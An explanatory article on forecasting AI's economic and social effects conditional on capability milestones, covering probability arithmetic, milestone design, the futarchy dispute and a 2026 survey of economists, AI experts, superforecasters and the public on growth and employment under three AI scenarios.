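# Forecasting the effects of AI conditional on capability milestones

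## What it means to forecast AI's effects conditionally

A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome, assuming that a stated event, the condition, has happened. In AI forecasting, the condition is usually a capability milestone, such as AI systems matching human researchers on month-long projects or surpassing people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Forecasters then estimate what would follow for economic growth, employment, the pace of further AI research or the risk of a catastrophe.

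Ordinary forecasts of AI's effects combine two beliefs. Suppose an economist predicts that US GDP will grow by 2.5% in 2030. Her forecast depends on how capable she expects AI to be by then and on how she thinks capable AI affects an economy. A colleague could make the same forecast because he expects far better AI than she does but thinks it will affect the economy far less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) call such predictions "joint forecasts" of what AI can do and of how it spreads through the economy. Their paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveys economists and others about growth and jobs under three scenarios of AI progress.

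*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 30% for what AI might add to annual growth over the next decade, a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects many of these estimates and the assumptions behind them. One of the lowest is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who found a total productivity gain of no more than 0.71% over ten years. He assumed that 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, and that automating a task would cut its labour costs by 27%. His estimate therefore combines a belief about AI, mainly in the 20%, with a belief about firms and prices, mainly in the 23%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula but read the evidence on its inputs differently,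 and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's annual figure.

Korinek and Suh, also in Cunningham's table, have growth rising to about 18% a year if machines can do all human work within 20 years. Acemoglu was estimating what AI will do in the next ten years. A reader who thinks full automation is decades away could accept both results, even though they seem to conflict.

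### Conditions, milestones, timelines and takeoff

An unconditional forecast is a forecaster's all-things-considered view, averaged over every way the condition could turn out. If she thinks a breakthrough is likely, her unconditional forecast already accounts for it, so that forecast differs from one for a world in which AI stalls, though the two are easy to confuse.

GATE, a model of AI and growth from the research group Epoch AI, yields 30% annual growth in world output by 2035 under its default settings. That figure is conditional on the model and those settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, gave his unconditional view in a remark that Cunningham quotes. He wrote that he does not personally predict growth like that for the United States over the next ten years, because he expects it to take longer and the model may be wrong.

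The milestone is the capability event that serves as the condition. It concerns what AI systems can do, not how many firms use them. Karger and colleagues told their respondents this explicitly, and reminded them that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting new systems into old workplaces could delay real-world use.

Timelines are beliefs about when a milestone will arrive, while takeoff is how fast AI capabilities advance after that. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast the two separately in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to their scenario *AI 2027*. Their timelines forecast runs from the present to the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their takeoff forecast runs from that point to wildly superhuman capabilities, and is conditional on the coder arriving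 in March 2027. Takeoff in this sense refers only to capabilities. AI could improve very quickly for a year or two while GDP barely changed, if firms were slow to adopt it or governments restricted it.

### From the milestone to society

That leaves a chain of three events: the milestone arrives, AI progress speeds up, and society changes. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, based a pilot survey about acceleration and catastrophe on this chain. One of its two main questions was how likely AI progress would be to run more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. The other was about extreme effects on society, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a single year, if progress did speed up that much.

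The links deserve separate questions because the evidence for each is different. Evidence about when the milestone will arrive comes from benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do, and from surveys of when people expect them to do more. Evidence about how much progress would speed up comes from models of the research process. In some of these models, METR notes, many years of progress happen within months once AI agents do the research, though others doubt that progress would speed up so much. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect very fast progress, but they also describe the main limit on it. If AI made writing code a hundred times faster, research as a whole would speed up much less, because teams would still have to wait for experiments to run and then interpret the results.

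The evidence about the change in society comes mostly from economic history and economic theory, and neither gives a firm answer. Even very powerful technologies have sometimes taken decades to show up in national statistics. Karger and colleagues point out that standard models do not settle how rapid technological change affects employment in the short run, partly because automating some tasks makes workers who do the remaining tasks more valuable.

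AI can also change society without first accelerating AI research. For example, AI systems good enough to do most clerical work might put clerks out of a job. The survey of economists therefore links AI capabilities directly to growth and jobs, with no questions about acceleration.

### The arithmetic

Two rules of probability tie conditional and unconditional forecasts together. Both are textbook material, and KTH's *Some useful results from probability theory*, a one-page sheet from the Swedish technical university, sets them out. They start from the definition of a conditional probability. For an outcome A and a condition C,

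P(A|C) = P(A and C) / P(C)

A conditional probability is the share of the probability a forecaster gives to the condition that falls on worlds where the outcome also happens. Calculating it requires dividing by P(C), the probability of the condition, so it is undefined when P(C) is zero. A forecaster who is certain that a milestone won't arrive therefore has no conditional probability to report. One who gives the milestone a 1% chance does have one, but must reason about a world she thinks is very unlikely.

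The law of total probability then says that

P(A) = P(A|C)P(C) + P(A|not C)P(not C)

The unconditional probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, and the weights are the chances of the condition holding or failing. For a quantity such as growth, which has a size rather than a yes-or-no answer, the law of total expectation does the same with averages. Writing E(X) for the expected value of X,

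E(X) = E(X|C)P(C) + E(X|not C)P(not C)

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% in 2030 without the milestone and 4% with it, and gives the milestone a 25% chance. Her unconditional forecast must be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%. If she also thinks growth has a 60% chance of exceeding 3% with the milestone and an 8% chance without it, her unconditional probability of growth above 3% is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 8% = 21%.

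Other forecasters who also expect 2% growth without the milestone could arrive at the same 2.5% overall. One might give the milestone a 50% chance and expect 3% growth if it is reached, while another might give it a 5% chance and expect 12%. All three forecasters would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for the unconditional number. Yet if the milestone is reached, the one expecting 12% foresees an economy that could double in about six years, while the one expecting 3% foresees a good but unremarkable decade.

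Studies often use more than two cases. A scenario set is a handful of descriptions of AI progress meant to cover every possibility without overlap. Forecasters assign each scenario a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Karger and colleagues used scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The same laws apply, with one term for each scenario instead of one for C and one for not C. The second law holds for means but generally not for medians, which surveys frequently ask for.

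The definition of conditional probability also yields a formula for the whole chain. Write M for the milestone, F for faster AI progress and S for the change in society:

P(M and F and S) = P(M) × P(F|M) × P(S|M and F)

With made-up values of 40%, 30% and 20%, the product is 2.4%. This is the probability of reaching S by that one route. The total probability of S is higher if society could change in the same way without the milestone or without the acceleration.

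### Who asks, and who answers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) contributed to both the survey of economists and METR's pilot. FRI builds on the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk (*About FRI*). It also collects forecasts conditional on policies a government might adopt. METR came to the subject from testing AI models. Metaculus, a forecasting website where members of the public post and answer questions, launched a format called conditional pairs in *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023). Users forecast the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. Combined with a forecast of the other event, these two probabilities give the overall probability of the first event by the law of total probability.

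Academic economists started working on conditional forecasts more recently. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago led the 2026 survey with Otto Kuusela of FRI, and their co-authors include economists at Yale, Toronto and Stanford. A conditional forecast doesn't require a panel, and Kokotajlo and Lifland based theirs on their own judgement and a computer simulation.

Organisers of forecasting panels usually want members with different kinds of knowledge. The survey of economists also included AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the general public. METR's much smaller pilot included superforecasters and people with experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress.

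Superforecasters are generalists with a verified record of high accuracy in past tournaments. The name comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began sponsoring in 2011. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore recruited between 2,200 and 3,900 volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. The volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take tests of psychological and political knowledge. They then assigned probabilities to geopolitical events, using questions worded so that the outcomes would be indisputable. The researchers ranked everyone by accuracy, called the top 60 superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers,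 Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that the group's accuracy did not fall back towards the average over two years, as it would have if luck alone explained their ranking.

Karger and colleagues report that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in some year of the IARPA tournament. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and the company that runs the site then added them to the pool.

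It is uncertain how far a forecasting record in geopolitics carries over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that have since come due. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but on four measures of AI progress superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Accuracy on the short-run questions also did not correlate with any particular view of the long-run dangers. Superforecaster status is therefore good evidence of skill with probabilities, but rather weak evidence about what happens after an unprecedented milestone.

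### What the answers are for

One use of conditional forecasts is planning for a case that is unlikely but harmful. The invented forecaster expects growth of about 2% in one case and about 4% in the other, so a finance ministry that budgets for her average of 2.5% prepares for neither. Averaging is more misleading when a case is rarer and more extreme. A disaster that would follow a milestone with a 5% chance hardly moves the unconditional forecast, yet it may be what a government most needs to prepare for. The right preparation also depends on the case. Karger and colleagues suggest that targeted help for displaced workers may be the best policy if AI spreads slowly and unevenly, whereas rapid and broad automation may call for an overhaul of taxation and redistribution.

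METR had another reason to ask for conditional forecasts. Its main work is testing AI models, and it wanted to know what a striking test result would mean before getting one. So it described several hypothetical results and asked forecasters what they would expect if each one occurred.

The other main use of conditional forecasts is to locate disagreement. Two people who disagree about growth in 2050 can each say what they expect if AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030. If their answers match, they disagree about whether such AI is coming, and new benchmark results can bring them closer. If their answers are still far apart, they disagree about economics, which benchmark results won't do much to resolve. Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham the view that most of the dispute over AI's economic effects is about whether such AI is coming, and they designed their survey partly to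 test this.

The exercise can also show a forecaster what she believes. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who offhandedly gives some distant event a 10% chance. Asked about a related event, the expert estimates how likely it is, and how likely the first event would be if it happened and if it didn't. She combines these estimates using the law of total probability and gets 13%. The new figure may be no more accurate, but other people can now see the estimates behind it and dispute them individually.

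A forecast of what follows a milestone can depend on when the milestone arrives, because the arrival date is evidence of how hard the problem was. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 and reason that most of the barriers that could keep AI from matching the best researchers that year would have delayed the coder too. If the coder instead arrived in 2040, after many years of slow progress, there would be much weaker grounds for expecting the next step to come quickly.

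## Choosing and wording the milestone

Anyone designing a conditional forecast has to decide how much of the future the condition should describe. METR asked about one milestone at a time, which is quick to read and fairly easy to picture. But the case in which the milestone isn't reached covers everything from AI that falls just short to AI that stops improving altogether. A forecaster who gives one growth figure for that case has to average over scenarios with little in common.

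Karger and colleagues instead wrote three scenarios that describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, using five indicators: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Runs labs with human assistants and makes fast but incremental advances, for example in solar cells | Shortens years of research to months, weeks or days; produces bespoke cancer cures |
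| Coding | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of five days or less | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints alongside a human team | Could replace nearly the whole team | Matches or beats every human agent, and every paralegal and bookkeeper |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Good enough for a mainstream publisher after normal editing | Of Pulitzer or Booker standard |
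| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis can, are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

No real world will fit one column exactly, so the outcome is whichever scenario matches best overall. The three descriptions therefore cover every case. A 2030 world in which AI had stalled in 2026 would count as slow, and one far beyond the last column would count as rapid.

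### Capability or adoption

The instruction to consider capability and not adoption leaves adoption to be forecast, and Karger and colleagues asked in what share of their working hours people would get help from generative AI under each scenario. If the condition had been that most firms had replaced their clerks with AI, a forecast of clerical employment would have followed almost by definition.

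Adoption has some advantages as a condition, because statistical agencies can measure it and it is closer to the effects that most people care about. Capability is harder to observe in systems that few people use, and difficult to describe without mentioning use. In the slow scenario, for example, writers get a small productivity boost, which they could only get by using AI. Nobody could establish that robotaxis are 99.9% safer without a great many of them on the road. A respondent who noticed such details might assume wider adoption than one who followed the instruction strictly.

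### Who judges that the milestone has arrived

METR's pilot included three kinds of condition, each with a deadline of 2027. One was a benchmark result, a score of 1.4 on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks that take a person about a day. Another was a described ability, with AI systems doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The third was a consensus among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers.

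A benchmark score is the easiest of these to check, but it may be a poor measure of the ability that matters. One of METR's participants noted that RE-Bench has a small, fixed set of tasks, so developers could unintentionally train their systems to the test. Another doubted that it captures novelty and open-ended planning, which seem important for speeding up research. Describing the ability directly avoids this problem, but someone then has to judge whether an AI system has it. A panel can do that, although forecasters must then predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology.

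Karger and colleagues described a set of scenarios and asked respondents to imagine a panel judging them at the end of 2030. The panel would include AI experts from universities and industry, economists and AI policy experts, and each panellist would pick the scenario that best matched the world at that time. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and the instructions told them to allow for disagreement among the panellists.

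Respondents could easily misread this wording. The survey also showed them the results of an earlier exercise, in which 361 experts estimated how a similar panel would vote. On average, the experts expected 29.8% of panellists to choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. These figures are expected vote shares, though they look like probabilities for the three scenarios. A forecaster who was certain of exactly that split should give the moderate scenario a probability of 100%, since it would win. Anyone who started from the shares when setting their own probabilities was estimating how the votes would divide instead of which scenario would win.

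Panels can also change their standards. By 2030 people may be so used to capable AI that a publishable machine-written novel no longer impresses them. Karger and colleagues guarded against this by tying many of the tests to conditions in 2025, such as what publishers would accept and what professionals earned.

They also asked about two narrower milestones but did not use them as conditions. One was a household robot on sale to the public that could do at least four of five chores as well as the median person, succeeding in more than 99% of attempts. The chores were filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. The same robot had to do all four. The other milestone was that frontier AI systems "generally" carry out requests correctly, avoid "obvious harms" and need little oversight for "most tasks". In both cases the median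 panellist had to agree that the milestone had been met. Panellists who had seen the same robot would probably agree on whether it qualified, but they could easily disagree about what counts as "generally".

### Dates, cost and reliability

Specifying a date for the milestone gives forecasters roughly the same world to think about and lets the organisers settle the question, but it forces people who expect the milestone much later to imagine a history they find implausible. Leaving out the date avoids this problem, but each forecaster then assumes their own. Asked about the economy in 2050, someone who expects the milestone in 2030 will describe twenty years of its effects, while someone who expects it in 2048 will describe two. Asking about the five years after the milestone, whenever it comes, removes that mismatch, though the milestone's date would still be evidence about later progress.

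Cost matters because an AI system that could do a clerk's daily work for a million dollars a day would have almost no effect on clerks. Karger and colleagues therefore counted a capability as achieved only if the computation cost no more than the salary of a suitable human professional in 2025 working on the task for the same amount of time. This rule covers only computation, so a household robot could pass even if its body cost more than most families could afford. It also sets only a maximum price, so AI that costs as much as a worker and AI that costs a hundredth as much both pass, though they would have very different effects on employment. Karger and colleagues also required the system to be reliable, which typically meant at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living.

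### How the wording can fail

Each scenario combines several abilities, and two people can accept the same scenario while imagining different AI capabilities. One economist might take the rapid scenario literally and assume robots that can work in any home or factory. Another might assume excellent software but clumsy robots. If the second economist forecasts less growth, the difference will appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics, even though part of it is about what AI can do.

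Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken their case against Cunningham's view that the dispute is mostly about AI. In response, they cite the explanations that respondents wrote alongside their forecasts. Respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. From this, they conclude that ambiguity probably explains little of the disagreement.

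That is only partly reassuring, because some respondents seem to have taken the scenarios as written while others assumed weaker robots. This makes their answers harder to compare, since robots determine how much physical work AI can take over. The survey does allow a check, because respondents also divided 100 points among the five indicators according to which would have the largest economic impact if it alone improved. If those who gave robotics the most points also had unusual growth forecasts, that would suggest that bundling the indicators matters. Separating the indicators completely is impractical, since five indicators at three levels make 243 combinations.

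Thresholds cause a similar problem even when everyone reads the text the same way. Suppose two economists agree that growth would be 3% if AI progress only just met the threshold for "rapid" and 6% if it went far beyond it. One thinks rapid progress would have a 10% chance of going that far, so she forecasts 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 6% = 3.3%. The other puts the chance at 50% and forecasts 4.5%. The whole gap comes from their beliefs about AI, a possibility that Karger and colleagues also mention. This makes disagreements about AI harder to separate from disagreements about economics, because people who are optimistic about AI will tend to expect it to overshoot whatever threshold the study sets.

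Forecasters can interpret even a precisely defined milestone differently. METR asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018. It still found signs that participants had understood the idea differently. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split.

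A milestone can also be too likely to be useful. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 20% chance overall and is 95% sure that the milestone will be reached, then by the law of total probability her forecast given the milestone must lie between (20% − 5%) / 95%, or about 16%, and 20% / 95%, or about 21%. Her conditional forecast will be close to her overall one whatever she believes about AI. The RE-Bench score had this defect, because many participants already expected AI to reach it by 2027. If the forecaster instead gives the milestone a 1% chance, her overall forecast of 20% is compatible with any conditional forecast from 0% to 100%. Her conditional forecast may then be very informative, but her other answers don't help to check it.

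### A condition is evidence as well as a cause

Even a perfectly worded milestone does not isolate the effects of AI. If AI progress was rapid, then investors probably kept paying for data centres, governments probably didn't ban large training runs, and no war cut off the supply of chips. These conditions also affect growth in ways that don't depend on AI.

Suppose the coming years are equally likely to be peaceful or troubled by conflict. Rapid AI progress has a 40% chance in peace and a 10% chance in conflict, because conflict disrupts trade and investment. Economic growth without rapid AI progress would be 2.5% in peace and 1% in conflict, and rapid AI progress would add one percentage point in both cases.

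Overall, rapid AI has a 25% chance. If it happens, the chance that the world is peaceful rises to 0.5 × 40% / 25% = 80%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.5 × 60% / 75% = 40%. The two conditional forecasts are therefore

E(growth | rapid) = 0.8 × 3.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.2%

E(growth | not rapid) = 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.6%

The gap is 1.6 points, although AI adds only one. The other 0.6 points come from peace and would remain even if AI had no effect on growth. The error can also go the other way. If conflict made governments race to build AI, so that the 40% and the 10% changed places, the forecasts would be 2.3% and 1.9%, and AI would seem to add only 0.4 points.

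The outcome can also affect the condition, since a booming economy pays for more AI research. Asking about an outcome well after the milestone reduces this problem, as the survey's questions about 2050 do. But its questions about 2030 concern growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Because the growth comes first, these forecasts partly reflect what a strong or weak economy would suggest about AI.

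### The dispute over futarchy

People who study prediction markets have argued about this problem for years. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price estimates the event's probability. A conditional market refunds every bet unless some other event happens first. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, an idea he later called futarchy when applied to government. A company's board could run one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the share price if it keeps him, then choose the option with the higher price.

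The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prediction markets estimate the wrong quantity. They estimate P(A|B), the probability of A when one observes B, but a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A when someone brings B about. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little, if at all.

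Dynomight applies the point to Tesla. Suppose traders think that replacing Elon Musk would slightly raise the share price, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and might wreck the company to ruin him. If the board fired Musk, the rumour would seem more credible. Traders would then pay less for shares in the world where Musk is out, even though they think removing him would itself help the company. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which Dynomight dates to 2015, made the general argument earlier.

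The problem can persist even if the board promises to do whatever the market recommends. Dynomight shows this with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and refund the bets on the other coin. Coin B is the better bet, even though coin A is more likely to land heads. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and bets on it will be refunded.

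Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that they differ only when the decision rests on information that the market price doesn't reflect. He proposes letting insiders trade, making the time of the decision clear, and randomly rejecting perhaps 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. He acknowledges that the random rejections correct only the estimate of what happens if a proposal is rejected. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he replies to the coin example. He agrees that coin B's price would be badly biased, and attributes the bias to new information appearing after traders set the price but before someone decides. He thinks practical markets can avoid that sequence, for instance by offering "wait" as a third option each time a decision is possible.

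Someone has also run the coin example as a real market, revealing the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, traders bid B far above A before the reveal, but the prices were right by the close. That result fits both positions, because the bias is real and it went away once the traders knew everything relevant to the decision.

Hanson's remedies all need a decision-maker, and no one decides whether AI progress will be rapid. A comment under *No, Futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* makes a similar point. Someone who fears that Apple will sue might want to know the causal probability that Apple would win, but cannot make Apple choose at random whether to sue. FutureSearch holds that a conditional forecast can be read causally if a specific person supplies the context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. A capability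 milestone several years away fails at least two of these conditions, because no specific person decides whether it is reached and it is not soon. Dynomight's advice for conditional markets therefore applies well to surveys about AI: they are worth running, but people should treat the results like observational statistics.

### Asking for the causal effect

Whether this matters depends on the forecast's purpose. A finance ministry preparing for rapid AI progress wants the ordinary conditional forecast, including any peace or investment that tends to come with such progress. A government deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down needs an estimate of AI's causal effect.

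Karger and colleagues used causal wording in another part of their survey. They asked how six policies, including a job guarantee, would change economic growth and labour force participation, and told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. Without that instruction, a forecaster might reason that Congress would guarantee jobs only in a deep slump, and count the slump's effects as effects of the policy.

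A question about AI could follow the same pattern: "Suppose an unexpected discovery brings AI to the rapid scenario by the end of 2030, and investment, policy and international relations before the discovery are as you would otherwise expect. How much higher or lower would growth be over the next five years than in the same world without the discovery?" The surprise is roughly equivalent to a coin flip, because it gives the forecaster no reason to revise her view of everything else.

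Organisers can instead ask for separate forecasts under each background condition and combine them using the original probabilities. In the example above, growth with rapid AI becomes 0.5 × 3.5% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.75%, and growth without it becomes 0.5 × 2.5% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.75%. The difference is one point, the same as under each background condition. This works only if the organisers have thought of every background condition that matters, and each one they add multiplies the number of questions.

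Either version also has to specify how forecasters should treat policy changes after the milestone. Some of the survey's respondents thought that rapid AI would make a universal basic income inevitable. A basic income introduced for that reason would be an effect of AI, but a forecaster who holds policy fixed would leave it out. One economist argued that a large federal AI programme would make the rapid scenario more likely. If such a programme came before the milestone, any growth it produced through ordinary construction spending would not be an effect of rapid AI.

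## Asking about growth and jobs under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Karger and colleagues presented their three scenarios to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at companies that build or apply frontier models and 25 studied AI policy at American research institutions. All participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both based on their overall view of where AI is heading and assuming that each scenario comes true.

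### Who answered

The organisers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, finished the survey. The organisers then dropped 26 who did not meet their criteria, such as a minimum number of citations for economists. Among superforecasters, whom the organisers knew from earlier projects, 38 of 54 finished.

The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received a flat $30, later raised to $40. The best written explanations also won prizes of $100 to $500. None of the payments depended on accuracy, which nobody could have checked for years.

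A 3% response rate matters if the people who answered think differently about AI from those who didn't. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those on the invitation list. Only two of the 69 came from the pool of well-known economists, which included every living Nobel laureate in the subject. Karger and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving more weight to economists from under-represented continents and levels of experience. The weights lowered the growth forecasts slightly and made the labour force participation forecasts more extreme, especially for 2050. But they can't correct for differences in belief. Economists who dismiss the idea of rapid AI progress, for example, might well have declined to spend eight hours taking part.

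### What they had to fill in

Respondents answered general questions about AI and the economy, then assigned probabilities to the three scenarios they had read. Next, they made some short-term forecasts, then forecast growth and other economic outcomes, and finally forecast the effects of six policies.

For GDP growth, each respondent gave a median for the unconditional case and for each of the three scenarios, but gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional and rapid cases. This came to eight numbers for each year, or sixteen for growth alone. Asking for ranges in every case would have lengthened an already long survey, but without them there is no direct evidence of how uncertain respondents were about growth under slow or moderate progress.

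"Growth in 2030" means the average for 2025 to 2029 and "growth in 2050" means the average for 2045 to 2049, but the scenarios for both describe AI at the end of 2030. A 2050 forecast under rapid progress is therefore about an economy that has had very capable AI for almost twenty years, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much further AI would have advanced by then.

After checking the answers for coherence, Karger and colleagues took each group's median answer for each percentile. A group's "10th percentile" is therefore the median of its members' 10th percentiles. Together, the group's percentiles indicate how unsure a typical member is, but they mostly leave out how much members disagree.

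### The forecasts

These are the average probabilities that three of the groups gave to each scenario:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI experts' forecasts were close to the economists'. In Karger and colleagues' summary of their survey, AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance on average, and economists gave it 61%. The median AI expert gave rapid progress a 15% chance, and the median economist gave it 10%.

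The next table shows each group's median forecasts in per cent. The unconditional forecast is before the slash, and the forecast assuming rapid progress is after it. Productivity means total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, and the wealth share is the percentage of total wealth that the richest 10% of households own.

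| | Recent value | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.4 | 2.5 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | | 2.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 5.3 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 4.5 |
| Productivity growth, 2030 | 1.0 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
| Productivity growth, 2050 | | 1.5 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 1.3 / 2.5 |
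| Participation, 2030 | 62.6 | 61.0 / 59.3 | 61.3 / 60.0 | 62.0 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 60.2 |
| Participation, 2050 | | 58.3 / 55.0 | 59.7 / 54.0 | 58.2 / 54.6 | 60.0 / 58.0 |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 71.2 | 73.2 / 75.0 | 72.9 / 75.0 | 72.1 / 74.4 | 72.0 / 75.0 |
| Wealth share, 2050 | | 75.0 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 80.0 | 74.5 / 75.0 | 75.0 / 80.0 |

A few of these figures differ within the paper, all by less than half a point. The economists' forecast of participation in 2030 under rapid progress is 59.3% in the text and the appendix but 59.1% in the chart, probably because the chart covers 60 economists and the appendix covers 63. The table above follows the appendix for growth and participation.

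Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, yet their unconditional growth forecast is barely above the recent average. This is partly because they expected growth in 2030 to be only 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. They considered moderate progress the most likely outcome, and expected growth to stay close to its current rate even if AI could run laboratories with human assistants and do five-day coding jobs.

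The economists expect larger changes in the rapid scenario, though over decades. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts imply a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion implied by their unconditional forecasts. The United States has previously experienced the forecast levels of growth, labor force participation and wealth concentration. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, participation was below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs, and the richest tenth last owned 80% of the wealth in 1939.

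Economists also expected ordinary households to get a small part of the gain. They forecast a median household income in 2050 of $100,000 with rapid progress, 7% above their unconditional forecast of $93,175, in an economy that would be 25% larger. They expected labour's share of income to fall from about 55% today to 45%, and AI experts expected it to fall to 40%.

The typical economist was very unsure about both growth and labor force participation. Under rapid progress, the 10th to 90th percentile range for 2050 was 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and 45.5% to 61.0% for participation. At the low end, more than a quarter of the workforce would have left it, while at the high end participation would be almost unchanged.

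Economists and the public disagreed most sharply on the policy questions. About 72% of economists supported retraining grants for displaced workers, which they thought would raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point if AI progress is rapid. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise it more, but only 13.7% supported one, compared with 57.1% of the public. The two groups' economic forecasts are too similar to explain this gap, so they must disagree about what a job guarantee would cost or what an economy should achieve.

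### Where the 10 million lost jobs come from

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. They derived this number by comparing the economists' median forecasts of the participation rate in 2050 with rapid progress (55.0%) and with slow progress (59.2%). No respondent forecast the number itself. The starting point was the February 2026 rate of 62%.

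Fall with rapid progress: 62.0% − 55.0% = 7.0 points

Fall with slow progress: 62.0% − 59.2% = 2.8 points

Fall attributed to AI: 7.0 − 2.8 = 4.2 points, or 60% of the total

People: 4.2% × 270 million adults ≈ 11 million

They round this down to 10 million and call AI's share of the decline "roughly half", because the calculation is crude.

The estimate of 10 million is right only if AI displaces hardly anyone in the slow scenario, so that the 2.8 points are all due to ageing and other trends. But economists expected generative AI to assist with a quarter of all working hours by 2050 even in that scenario. If it pushed some people out of work, 10 million is too low. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects participation of about 62.1% in the late 2040s. Measured against that baseline, rapid progress would remove 7.1% of adults from the labour force,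 or 19 million people, nearly double the first estimate. The office may just be more optimistic than these economists about ageing and immigration, so 19 million is not a better estimate.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the scenarios does not isolate the causal effect of AI. They also note that the population will grow, which would raise the number.

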